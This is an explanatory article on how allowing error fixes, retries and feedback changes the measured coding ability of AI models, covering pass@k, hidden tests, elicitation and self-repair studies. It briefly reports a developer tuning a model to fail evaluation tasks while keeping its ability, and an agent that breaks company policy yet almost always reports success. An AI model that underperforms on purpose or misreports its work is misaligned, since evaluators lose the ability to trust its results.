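# Manual and Self-Directed Error Fixing in Evaluations of AI Coding Ability

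## First attempts, repaired attempts and elicitation

Researchers measure an AI model's coding ability by giving it programming tasks and running tests on the code it writes. In the simplest setup, the model gets one try at each task, and a program that fails because of one wrong character scores the same as no program. People usually write software by running a draft, reading the error message and fixing the fault. An AI model can do the same, alone or with a person's help. Its score then depends on which corrections the evaluator allows, how many, and who makes them.

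A small task shows the possibilities. The model has to write a function that counts the odd numbers from 1 to n, including n itself, and it submits this Python program:

```
def count_odds(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        if i % 2 == 1:
            total += 1
    return total
```

In Python, `range(1, n)` stops at n − 1, so the loop never reaches n. For n = 4 the function still correctly returns 2, because 4 is even. For n = 5 it also returns 2, but the right answer is 3. Changing the range in the third line to `range(1, n + 1)` fixes this off-by-one error.

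Suppose the evaluator tests the function with n = 5 and the program fails. Under the strictest rules, the evaluator records a failure and goes on to the next task.

A more lenient evaluator might use blind resampling, which means giving the model the original task again without any information about the failed attempt. A model's output varies from run to run, so the second program may well have the right loop.

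In self-repair, the model gets its failed program back, usually with an error message or a test result, and rewrites it. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) breaks the process into steps. A model writes a program, and the evaluator's software runs it on the tests. If a test fails, a feedback model receives the faulty program and the error message and briefly explains what went wrong. A repair model then uses that explanation to write a new version. One model can do both tasks, and in practice it can write the explanation and the new program in a single response.

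A person can also help fix the error, either by explaining the mistake and leaving the model to write the correction (human feedback) or by typing the missing `+ 1` into the file (a manual patch).

### How tests score a program

Comparing the text of a submission with a reference solution, as many evaluators did for years, is misleading. The faulty loop above differs from a correct one by only a few characters, so a measure of textual similarity would rate it highly. The same measure would give a low rating to the one-line program `return (n + 1) // 2`, which is always right but looks nothing like the loop. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for measuring functional correctness instead. The evaluator runs the program on a set of unit tests, short checks that compare its output with the expected output, and accepts it only if it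 passes them all. Chen and colleagues pointed out that human developers judge code in much the same way.

Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model receives the opening line of a function and a docstring, the comment that describes what the function should do. With so few tests, a wrong program can pass. For example, the faulty `count_odds` would pass a suite that used only even values of n. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses a version called HumanEval+, which adds about 764 tests to each problem to catch subtler errors.

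Benchmarks of real software maintenance apply the same principle. SWE-bench Verified is a set of repair tasks from popular Python projects. The model receives the code from before the fix and a written report of the problem, called an issue, but no test that exposes the bug. It writes a patch, or set of changes to the code, and the evaluator applies it. According to the research group Epoch AI, the evaluator then runs some tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and others that passed before and should still pass.

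The scoring tests decide the result. A model may also have visible tests, which it can read or run while it works. Many HumanEval docstrings contain a few worked examples. If the only example in the `count_odds` docstring were that n = 4 yields 2, the faulty program would pass it but fail a scoring test with an odd n.

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the tests an AI system can use during its run from those that determine its score. Its tasks require the system to make scientific programs run faster without changing what they compute. During its run, the system can repeatedly call a public test that rebuilds the program, runs it on a few inputs, typically two, and reports either whether the output is correct and how long it took, or which step failed. The checking code stays hidden. A private verifier then rebuilds the submission and runs it on typically four inputs,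 usually including some that are larger than the public ones or freshly randomised. Only the verifier's results count. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), a method for developing an AI system's instructions from a specification, similarly uses 40 to 70 per cent of the tests to guide revisions and the rest only for reporting.

Some repair experiments do not separate the tests used for feedback from those used for grading. Olausson and colleagues used the full set of tests both to produce the error messages and to decide success. In that setup, a message that `count_odds(5)` returned 2 instead of 3 gives the model the expected answer to one of the grading tests. If the model instead repairs its program against visible tests and is graded on hidden ones, a pass is better evidence that the program does what the task asked, because the program must also work on inputs the model has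 not seen.

Hidden tests are fair only if the task description covers what they check. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes test instances, which a benchmark may withhold, from requirements, which it must state. If the specification asks for support of two data formats, JSON and CSV, a hidden test may use an unfamiliar JSON file but not a file in another format, such as YAML. Similarly, if the `count_odds` task had not said whether to include n itself, the original loop would have been a reasonable reading and the task would have been at fault. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks. A task could ask for a script without giving a file path while the tests looked for it at one particular path, in which case correcting the failure would repair the evaluation more than the program.

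### Counting attempts

The standard measures of success are pass@1 and pass@k. For a given task, pass@1 is the probability that a single program from the model passes the scoring tests, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independently generated programs does. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

The obvious way to find pass@k is to generate k programs per task and see whether any of them passes. Chen and colleagues warned that this gives noisy results. They generated a larger number of programs, n, for each task (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and calculated

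pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the pool are all failures.

Say a model writes ten programs for the `count_odds` task and three pass, so n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 2, there are C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs of programs, and in C(7, 2) = 21 of them both programs fail. The estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The estimate of pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. If fewer than k programs fail, every choice of k programs includes a success, so the estimate is 1.

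If 3 of 10 programs pass, the chance that at least one of two randomly chosen programs passes is 1 − (7/10 × 6/9), or about 0.53. The shortcut 1 − 0.7² gives 0.51, which is too low because it puts the first failed program back in the pool, where the second pick can land on it again. Chen and colleagues proved that their formula is right on average. Any k of the n programs are themselves k independent attempts, so if the model's true pass rate is p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over every possible choice of k programs leaves that figure unchanged.

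A high pass@k can overstate a model's usefulness, because the measure counts a problem as solved if any of the k programs works, even if the user couldn't tell which one. Chen and colleagues compare it to having an oracle that knows the unit tests and picks the best program. A programmer who accepts a suggestion from an autocomplete tool has no such oracle. Chen and colleagues nonetheless saw repeated sampling as an approximation to real programming, which involves changing approach and fixing bugs. For work in which every run has to succeed, Anthropic describes a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts pass. A system that succeeds 75 per cent of the time has a pass@3 of about 98 per cent and a pass^3 of about 42 per cent.

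None of these measures involves a correction. Measuring the effect of corrections requires two scores. The first-attempt score is the share of tasks that a model's first submission passes. The repaired score is the share it passes once the evaluator allows a stated kind and number of corrections. The repair gap is the repaired score minus the first-attempt score, in percentage points. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks on its first attempt and another 12 after one round of self-repair, its repaired score is 72 per cent and its repair gap is 12 points. The gap means little unless the report states which corrections were allowed, because three rounds of self-repair, or one hint from a person, could produce a very different gap from the same first attempts.

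A gap also does not by itself show that the model can repair anything. In the worked example, a second independent try raised the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.53 without the model being told what was wrong. The gain from a second try depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. If all ten programs pass on each of three tasks and all ten fail on each of the other seven, the average pass@1 is still 0.30, but pass@2 is also 0.30 because trying again never helps. Two models with the same first-attempt score can therefore gain very different amounts from blind resampling alone.

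A comparison between repair and resampling should give each method the same number of attempts or the same amount of generated text. Olausson and colleagues adapted pass@k to do this. If a model writes two programs and then ten repairs of each, it has produced 2 + 2 × 10 = 22 programs, so the fair comparison is with 22 fresh ones.

### Scaffolds, agents and elicitation

A language model on its own only produces text. To run `count_odds(5)` and get the answer back, it needs a scaffold (some developers say "harness"), a program that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the results. An agent is a model that works in a loop inside a scaffold, choosing its own next steps towards a goal. Testing an agent means testing the model and scaffold together, so Liu and colleagues describe each of their 16 agents as a pair. For instance, they ran GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and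 the Claude models in Claude Code. They caution that the scores compare these combinations, not the models alone.

Agents also make it less clear what counts as a first attempt. An agent can write the faulty loop, run it, notice that 5 gives 2, correct the third line and only then submit. The evaluator records a pass on the first submission. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of 110 tasks in a networked game engine, reports pass@1 on this basis. The submitted project must build with the hidden tests added and then pass all of them. In Accelerate Bench, the agent has eight hours to edit and test before the submission that counts. A first-attempt score may therefore include much self-repair for an agent, but none for a model that writes one program and stops.

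Building a scaffold is one kind of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the ability it has. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, stresses that evaluators try to elicit a level of performance that suits the purpose of the test, which is not always the upper limit of what a model can do. Even a study of typical performance needs some elicitation, since a prompt that works badly with a particular model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes techniques such as giving a model access to a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, and using scaffolds that guide a model through successive refinements of its response.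 The last two are closely related to blind resampling and self-repair.

Developers who use AI coding tools have their own tests and error messages, and they don't throw away a program because the first draft failed. A score from an evaluation that allows no corrections may therefore be a poor guide to what they will get from a model with modest further effort.

ARC Evals, now called METR, gave three further reasons for elicitation in its guidelines for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities. People may modify the model after the test, especially if its developer releases it openly or somebody steals it. If the developer keeps the model secure but offers it widely, many users will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to predict the most they might find. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the evaluation's specific tasks while keeping most of the underlying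 ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do. The guidelines target the abilities that a moderate amount of effort could bring out, without requiring evaluators to do all of that work beforehand. They therefore allow evaluators to patch spurious failures, which are easy to fix in a general way and do not reflect a limit of the model's ability. ARC Evals had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method and described its recommendations as reasoned guesses.

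Extra elicitation effort makes models harder to compare. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always judge outputs by the same criteria, but how strictly they standardise the way models produce those outputs should depend on what they want to learn. A ranking is hardly fair if one model gets three rounds of repair and another gets one, but the same unequal treatment might be sensible when estimating risk. Elicitation can also inflate a score when evaluators refine their prompts on the same tasks they use for the reported results, so the Network advises them to keep a separate set of tasks for the final result.

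Evaluators who allow corrections are usually looking for hidden capability, meaning ability that a given test does not show but that the model can demonstrate without being given the task's solution. That condition is hard to verify because a pass after correction does not show whose ability produced it. Every way of fixing the `count_odds` failure can end in the same program, with `range(1, n + 1)` in the third line, and the same test results. In blind resampling, the model writes the whole program but gets a second attempt. In self-repair, it locates the mistake from a report that 5 gave 2 instead of 3. If a person tells it that the loop stops one short, the person has diagnosed the error and the model only has to edit the code. In a manual patch, the person does both. A repaired score is therefore evidence about the model only to the extent that evaluators can separate the model's own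 contribution from the extra attempt and the help.

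## What different kinds of correction tell the model

A correction can help by adding new information to the model's prompt or by determining when to stop asking for new programs. The table lists nine kinds of correction, from those that use only what the model already had to those in which someone else supplies the fix.

| Correction | What enters the prompt | What usually decides when to stop |
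|---|---|---|
| Fresh try | The original task and nothing else | The scoring tests |
| Self-review | The model's own program and a request to check it | The model |
| Tests the model writes | Its program, its tests and the results of running them | The model, once its tests pass |
| Visible tests | Its program and the results of tests that came with the task | The model or scaffold, once those tests pass |
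| Bare notice of failure | The failed program and a statement that it is wrong | The scoring tests |
| Output from the scoring tests | The failed program and an error, or an input with the expected and actual results | The scoring tests |
| Another model's explanation | The failed program and a diagnosis | The scoring tests |
| A person's explanation | The failed program and a diagnosis from someone who may know the intended answer | The scoring tests or the person |
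| A person's edit | Possibly nothing, because the person changes the code directly | The person |

The order is approximate. A vague explanation from another model can contain less than a precise test failure, and evaluators often combine several kinds.

### Stopping at the first pass

Suppose that 30 per cent of a model's programs for a task are right, and that the evaluator allows three independent attempts. If the evaluator always grades the third program, the chance of success is 0.30, so the extra attempts don't help. If the evaluator runs the scoring tests on each program and stops at the first pass, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. If only a visible test is available, and half of the wrong programs pass it, submitting the first program that passes (or the third if none does) succeeds about 44 per cent of the time. The model gets the same prompt in all three cases, so the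 differences come entirely from how the evaluator selects a program.

Many repair experiments include this help. Olausson and colleagues stopped as soon as one program passed the full set of tests. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) counted a task as solved if any of up to eight retries passed. These procedures are fair when every method compared gets the same verdicts, but like pass@k they can overstate a model's usefulness.

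Using the correct answer to decide when a model stops revising can greatly raise its measured accuracy. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by having them answer questions, review their answers and answer again, for up to two rounds. When revision stopped as soon as the answer was correct, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 38.1 per cent after one round and was 41.8 per cent after two.

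Each CommonSenseQA question has five options. A model that guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried would gain about 6 points per round under the first stopping rule and reach about 88 per cent after two rounds. Guessing could therefore account for most of the apparent self-correction.

### Self-review with no outside signal

Huang and colleagues use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without outside feedback. In their experiments it generally lowered accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 to 89.0 per cent after two rounds. They think the models could not reliably tell whether their reasoning was right, so when asked to look again, they abandoned good answers as well as bad ones. The models dated from 2023, and none of the tasks involved writing code.

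Whether a second look pays depends on three quantities, which Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, sets out in a formula:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

A is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and H is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If R = 0.30 and H = 0.05, a model that starts at 50 per cent accuracy gains 12.5 percentage points, but one that starts at 90 per cent loses 1.5 because it has many more right answers to lose. At 90 per cent, revision helps only if R is more than nine times H.

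Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, school mathematics and causal reasoning. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading task, 10 of 28 in mathematics and 9 of 26 in causal reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points in mathematics, from only 17.4 per cent, even though it changed 19 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. On the reading task, more forceful instructions to switch answers spoiled more answers than they corrected.

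In reply to Huang and colleagues, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for self-correction. It includes tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as assigning true or false to variables so that a logical formula holds. On these formulas, self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76 to 94 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro from 97 to 100 per cent. Across the five models, no more than 2.1 per cent of all answers went from right to wrong. On a set of harder multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75 per cent of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25 per cent from right to wrong, a small net loss. The conclusion that models cannot self-correct is therefore too broad for current models, which can do so where they can check the answer.

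Code is much easier to check by running it than by reading it. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a 2026 review of ways to improve the quality of AI-written code, cites an earlier survey's finding that self-correction works mainly with reliable outside feedback, and that many positive reports rest on unfair evaluations. Two experiments from 2026 are consistent with this. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, a model's own uncertainty triggered revisions of its HumanEval programs, and pass@1 fell by 3 to 10 points in every configuration. Only feedback from running tests reliably helped. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, models predicted what their programs would output and revised them accordingly. Qwen3-32B and CWM, two open-weight models without special training for this, gained nothing and often did worse. They had difficulty predicting the outputs and did not use the resulting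 feedback.

Stronger models have also had trouble judging finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, review 2,180 changes that AI agents had made to real Python projects. Half of the changes were correct. The models' verdicts were right 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The Claude models and some others accepted most of the wrong code, while the three OpenAI models rejected about half of the correct code.

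Results on short functions are very different. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six smaller current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, a mix of correct and buggy programs to review without running them. The models accepted only about 1 per cent of the buggy programs. The difference is probably due to the kind of mistake. Most of Farrag's bugs were planted in functions of a few lines, whereas Cuadron and Gupta used mistakes that an agent had missed when it declared the work finished. Those are closer to the mistakes that self-review has to catch.

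Farrag's reviewers raised false alarms. They rejected 10.6 per cent of the programs labelled correct when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0 per cent when they also had to explain the fault and fix it. Many of the rejected programs had real defects, and correcting the labels lowered the rates to 3.7 and 5.9 per cent. Of the 406 edits that reviewers proposed for programs labelled correct, 17.5 per cent failed the tests or did not run, so a loop that always adopts the revised version will sometimes replace working code with broken code.

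None of these experiments had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 revise its own code without an outside signal, so the size of the effect for the newest models is unknown.

### Tests the model can run

A model with a scaffold can write and run a test. The result shows what the program does, but the expected answer comes from the model and may be wrong. If a model wrongly treats `count_odds` as excluding n, it may write a test that expects 2 for n = 5. Its faulty program will pass, and the loop will stop. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of submitting a wrong change.

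A model's self-written checks can also reject correct code. In *ExeCRE* (Dong, 2026), a typical self-correction method tested with GPT-5.2 gave misleading feedback on already correct programs an average of 113.2 times. Dong reduced this to 14.0 by running generated programs on many random inputs and estimating which programs to trust from the patterns of agreement.

Visible tests are more trustworthy because the expected answers come from the task, but code that passes them can still fail the evaluation. *ExecCritic* (2026) ends its repair loop when a local check passes or after five revisions, then uses a separate official evaluation to determine whether the code is right.

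The best-known early study of test feedback is by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*. They used Codex, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarCoder, all now several generations old. Their method repeats three steps: the model writes a program, explains it, and receives feedback on whether it is right. The prompt includes worked examples of the process. They compared four kinds of feedback:

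- a sentence saying that the program is wrong;
- the results of the unit tests, including any error message or wrong output;
- the test results together with the model's line-by-line explanation of its own code, a practice that programmers call rubber duck debugging;
- the test results together with an execution trace, in which the model works through the program step by step for one input.

The model writes the trace itself without running the program, so the trace adds no outside information and may be wrong. In one example, a function translated from C++ to Python should return 1 for an input of 9 but returns 1.8. The test result shows the wrong number. In the trace, the model follows the calculation to the division 9 / 5, which gives a whole number in the C++ program and a fraction in Python. The model then replaces `/` with `//`.

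The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved with each kind of feedback. TransCoder is a set of 560 such translation tasks, and MBPP is a set of 500 short Python problems. The second row is a control in which the model writes one more program, without any feedback, when its first one fails.

| | TransCoder, Codex | TransCoder, GPT-4 | MBPP, Codex | MBPP, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 80.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
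| One new program after a failure | 84.5 | 80.0 | 65.4 | 77.0 |
| Bare notice | 89.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Test results | 91.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Test results and explanation | 92.5 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 80.4 |
| Test results and trace | 87.9 | 89.5 | 70.8 | 80.2 |

For GPT-4 on TransCoder, most of the gain came from seeing the test results. On MBPP, more than half of its gain also appeared in the control, which gave the model only another attempt and a verdict based on all the tests. The comparison isn't quite even because the control allowed one new program while self-debugging allowed up to ten rounds, though most successes took no more than three.

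The bare notice in that table also depends on running the tests, because a failed test triggers it. When Chen, Lin and colleagues removed test execution, GPT-4's best result on TransCoder was 78.4 per cent, about 1 point above its first attempt, and on MBPP it was 76.4 per cent. With only a bare notice, Codex fell on MBPP from 61.4 to 57.6 per cent. Explanation helped Codex on Spider, a set of database queries that came without tests. The model compared its explanation of each query with the question, and its score rose from 77.5 to 80.8 per cent. GPT-4 gained only 0.4 points there.

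The two benchmarks also differ in how many tests the model sees. In TransCoder, it sees all ten of a task's tests, and the same tests determine the score. In MBPP, it sees one test while two stay hidden, so gains on MBPP are better evidence of improvement.

### What the scoring tests give away

Even a bare failure notice from the scoring tests gives the model information it could not reliably work out alone. Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that their last submission had failed outside verification and that they should fix it. GPT-5.6, continuing in the same conversation, repaired 30 per cent of its failures after one such notice. It repaired 46 per cent when the message also named the failing tests. With the bare notice, it took about three rounds to reach that rate. In a separate setup that began each repair in a new conversation, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 17 per cent with the bare notice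 and 45 per cent with the test names. Three families of models had already checked the task descriptions against the hidden tests, so the names probably helped agents find which stated requirement they had missed and didn't add new ones.

Telling a model that its work failed is useful only if it is true. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that false accusations led agents to damage correct work in up to 60 per cent of runs, on tasks designed so that the agent could not check the claim. By contrast, when Cuadron and Gupta falsely told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, in an ongoing conversation, that a coding request had failed, the models almost always changed something but broke the work less than 2 per cent of the time.

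Full test output can go further and complete the task description. Suppose the task says only "write a function that counts the odd numbers between 1 and n", without naming the function or saying whether n itself counts. The model writes `odd_count` and leaves n out. The scoring test calls `count_odds(5)`, and the run ends with this message:

```
NameError: name 'count_odds' is not defined
```

The model renames its function and tries again. The next message is:

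```
count_odds(5): expected 3, got 2
```

So n does count, and the model changes the range. Its third program passes. The evaluator records a failed first attempt and a successful repair, but the first program was a sound answer to the task as written. The model learned a name and a rule that only the tests contained. If the task had stated both, the same two messages would have pointed to real mistakes, and the repair would have been evidence that the model can debug.

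An evaluator can tell these cases apart by adding the missing facts to the original task and measuring the first-attempt score again. Huang and colleagues did this for a writing task in which the text had to include given concepts. An earlier study had reported large gains from self-correction, but its feedback prompt contained fuller instructions than its first prompt. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

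Something similar may explain some coding gains. Chen, Lin and colleagues noted that more than 10 per cent of the initial MBPP programs needed only a different order or type of function arguments. The visible test already showed how to call the function, so the feedback repeated information the model had failed to use. If every test had been hidden, the feedback would have given the model this information for the first time.

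Tests sometimes require a particular answer where the task leaves the question open, or require a wrong answer. In an audit of programs from popular benchmarks, Farrag found eight whose written requirements did not determine the valid input or the right answer, and three whose tests expected a wrong output. A model that repairs its code using such tests is learning which answers the benchmark accepts.

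Error messages also reveal some mistakes but not others. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent working in business software got clear errors for bad imports and wrong field names, but none for breaking a company policy or making a poor choice, and it almost always reported success. Such messages can bring out a model's ability to fix a program that crashes without correcting a misunderstanding of the task.

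### Explanations and edits from others

A failed test shows that a program is wrong for some input, but not which line to change or why. An explanation can provide both, but its value depends heavily on what the explainer has seen. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) paired open-weight models as students and teachers. After each wrong answer, the teacher wrote feedback and the student tried again, until a verifier accepted the answer or the student had made ten attempts. In some runs the teacher also saw the correct answer or a full solution. Smaller teachers tended to leak the solution when they had it, so in the main experiments teachers saw neither.

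On competitive programming problems, student models gained 17.8 points from unguided retries, 23.8 with their own feedback and 35.1 with feedback from the best teacher model. Retrying alone accounts for about half of the largest gain, which is somewhat inflated because Cupiał and colleagues picked the most successful teacher for each student. Even so, feedback from another model added much more than the student's own.

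A person who explains a mistake may use knowledge that is not in the task or the tests, such as what the client wanted or how the rest of the system behaves. Olausson and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4's explanations with human ones raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3 to 52.6 per cent. When a person patches the code by hand, a pass shows only that the rest of the model's program works once the fault is fixed.

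## How much self-repair adds, and compared with what

The repair gap includes whatever the model would have gained by simply trying again. Comparing self-repair with blind resampling at the same budget removes that part and can turn an apparent gain into a loss.

### Gains over a single attempt

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) measured the repair gap for seven models released in 2024 and 2025. When a program failed its tests, the model received the problem, its own program and the error message, and wrote a new version, with up to five attempts in all. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval and on a 257-problem version of MBPP.

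| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | After one repair | After four repairs | MBPP, first attempt | After one repair | After four repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 73.2 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 66.9 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 89.6 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 86.4 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 84.8 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 77.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 91.5 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 85.6 | 92.6 |
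| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 81.7 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 86.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 82.9 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 85.2 | 92.2 |

Every model scored higher with self-repair on both benchmarks, gaining 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. The first two repairs accounted for 76 to 95 per cent of the gain.

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the largest gap on HumanEval, but its first-attempt score is suspiciously low for what was then Google's flagship. The model mixed long passages of reasoning into its answers, and Arimbur's software sometimes failed to extract the program. The same problem affected Qwen3 when Arimbur switched on its reasoning mode. Its first-attempt score fell from 87.8 to 75.0 per cent and its repair gap grew from 4.9 to 14.0 points, but its final score was lower, at 89.0 per cent. In these cases repair partly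 made up for a fault in the evaluation software, so the larger gap didn't show that the model was better at debugging. Something similar happened in a small trial on 50 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none on its first attempt and eight after repairs. Arimbur attributes the initial zero to the problems' difficulty combined with their rules for reading input and printing output.

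The larger gaps on MBPP may have arisen partly because some prompts did not specify the function names that the tests required. HumanEval supplies each function's signature, the opening line that includes its name. An MBPP problem originally consists of a short description and a few tests, and the name appears only in the tests. Arimbur writes that the models received a signature and docstring on both benchmarks, which would have given them the name, but does not explain where the MBPP signatures came from or reproduce an MBPP prompt. If some prompts lacked the right name or order of arguments, the first error message could have supplied it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 23-point jump after one repair would fit that explanation, but it would also fit Arimbur's, which is that the low first scores left more room to improve and that faults in such short programs are easier to diagnose.

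Some errors are much easier to repair than others. On HumanEval, the models eventually fixed about 77 per cent of programs that failed because of an undefined name, about 66 per cent of those with invalid syntax, and only about 45 per cent of those that ran but gave a wrong answer (63 per cent on MBPP). The error message for an undefined name identifies the word that caused it, but when the answer is wrong, the model has to work out which part of its logic is at fault. Wrong answers were also the most common kind of failure for all seven models.

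Arimbur then compared repair with resampling on HumanEval for four of the models. Resampling meant generating five independent programs per problem and counting the problem as solved if any passed. Token counts, which measure text in the word fragments that models read and write, include both prompts and answers.

| Model | Self-repair, % solved | Resampling, % solved | Self-repair, tokens | Resampling, tokens |
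|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 79.9 | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 90.9 | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 86.0 | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 92.7 | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair becomes more competitive as models get stronger and always uses fewer tokens. The first conclusion is based on small differences, such as Llama 3.3 70B's lead of 2.4 points, which amounts to four problems. When Arimbur ran the same model again with the same repair prompt, its score after two repairs was 87.8 per cent instead of 90.9, so chance variation between runs can be larger than that lead.

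The repair loop seems to have used fewer tokens because it stopped as soon as a program passed. Llama 3.3 70B therefore wrote only about 236 programs for the 164 problems, while resampling apparently produced all five programs for every problem, or 820 in total. Each program took more tokens in the repair loop (roughly 475, compared with 280 in resampling) because a repair prompt also contains the failed code and the error. Resampling would probably have used fewer tokens than repair if it had also stopped at the first pass.

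### Counting the programs in a repair tree

Olausson and colleagues controlled more carefully for the number of programs generated. They treated self-repair as a tree that branches from the task into first programs, then into explanations of why those programs failed, and then into repairs. They compared the tree's pass rate with that of the same total number of programs written from scratch.

Olausson and colleagues generated one very large tree per task, with 50 initial programs, and repeatedly drew smaller trees from it at random, because generating thousands of separate trees would have cost too much. They tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all from 2023 or earlier, on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles that includes competition questions.

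On APPS, GPT-4's pass rate with ten first programs and one repair of each (20 programs) was 1.05 times its pass rate with 20 fresh programs. With two first programs and ten repairs of each (22 programs), it was only 0.97 times the rate with 22 fresh programs. If 20 fresh programs solved 60 per cent of the problems, for example, a ratio of 1.05 would mean solving 63 per cent.

The two trees are about the same size, but the first contains five times as many independent starting points. Some faulty programs are one small edit away from a correct one, and others take an approach that no small edit can rescue. Suppose that for some task 10 per cent of a model's first programs are right, 20 per cent are near misses whose repairs each succeed half the time, and the other 70 per cent are beyond repair. Ten first programs with one repair each then succeed with probability

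1 − (0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5)^10 ≈ 0.89

compared with 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88 for 20 fresh programs. With two first programs and ten repairs of each, there is a 0.7² = 0.49 chance that both are beyond repair, which caps the success rate at 51 per cent. Twenty-two fresh programs would reach 90 per cent. The invented numbers exaggerate the penalty, since a real benchmark also includes tasks that are easy or hopeless under any method. The mechanism is the one Olausson and colleagues propose: more first programs make it likelier that at least one is close enough to repair.

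They found that generating more initial programs consistently helped, while generating more repairs of the same programs helped little and sometimes lowered the score. Even the best settings beat fresh sampling only modestly. GPT-4 gained up to 8 per cent on APPS, and on HumanEval Code Llama gained up to 10 per cent and GPT-3.5 up to 3 per cent. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on APPS overall but up to 34 per cent on the competition problems. It was hard to predict where repair would help, because the tasks where repairs often succeed are usually also those where fresh programs often succeed.

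Measuring the budget by the number of programs slightly favours repair, since it leaves out the tokens used to write the explanations. Olausson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with total tokens as the budget and saw the same overall trends.

"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" tested whether poor diagnosis was holding the models back by having a stronger model explain the bugs. Code Llama made repairs from explanations by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 made repairs from explanations by GPT-4. Each pair beat both fresh sampling and ordinary self-repair by the weaker model at every budget. The weaker models could evidently fix many bugs that they couldn't diagnose, but each pair's score includes the stronger model's debugging ability as well as the weaker model's.

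Later work has looked for better ways to choose a branch. In *Make Every Expansion Count*, Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read test failures and proposed edits and pick the edit to try next. On trees known to contain a fix, the model needed an average of 11.5 new programs to find one, compared with 16.5 for random choice and 14.6 for the best existing method. This supports the idea that some failed programs are much closer to a solution than others, and that the error text helps to identify them. All the methods compared chose among repairs, so the result doesn't show whether starting afresh would have been better.

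### How a gain of 12 points became a loss of 6

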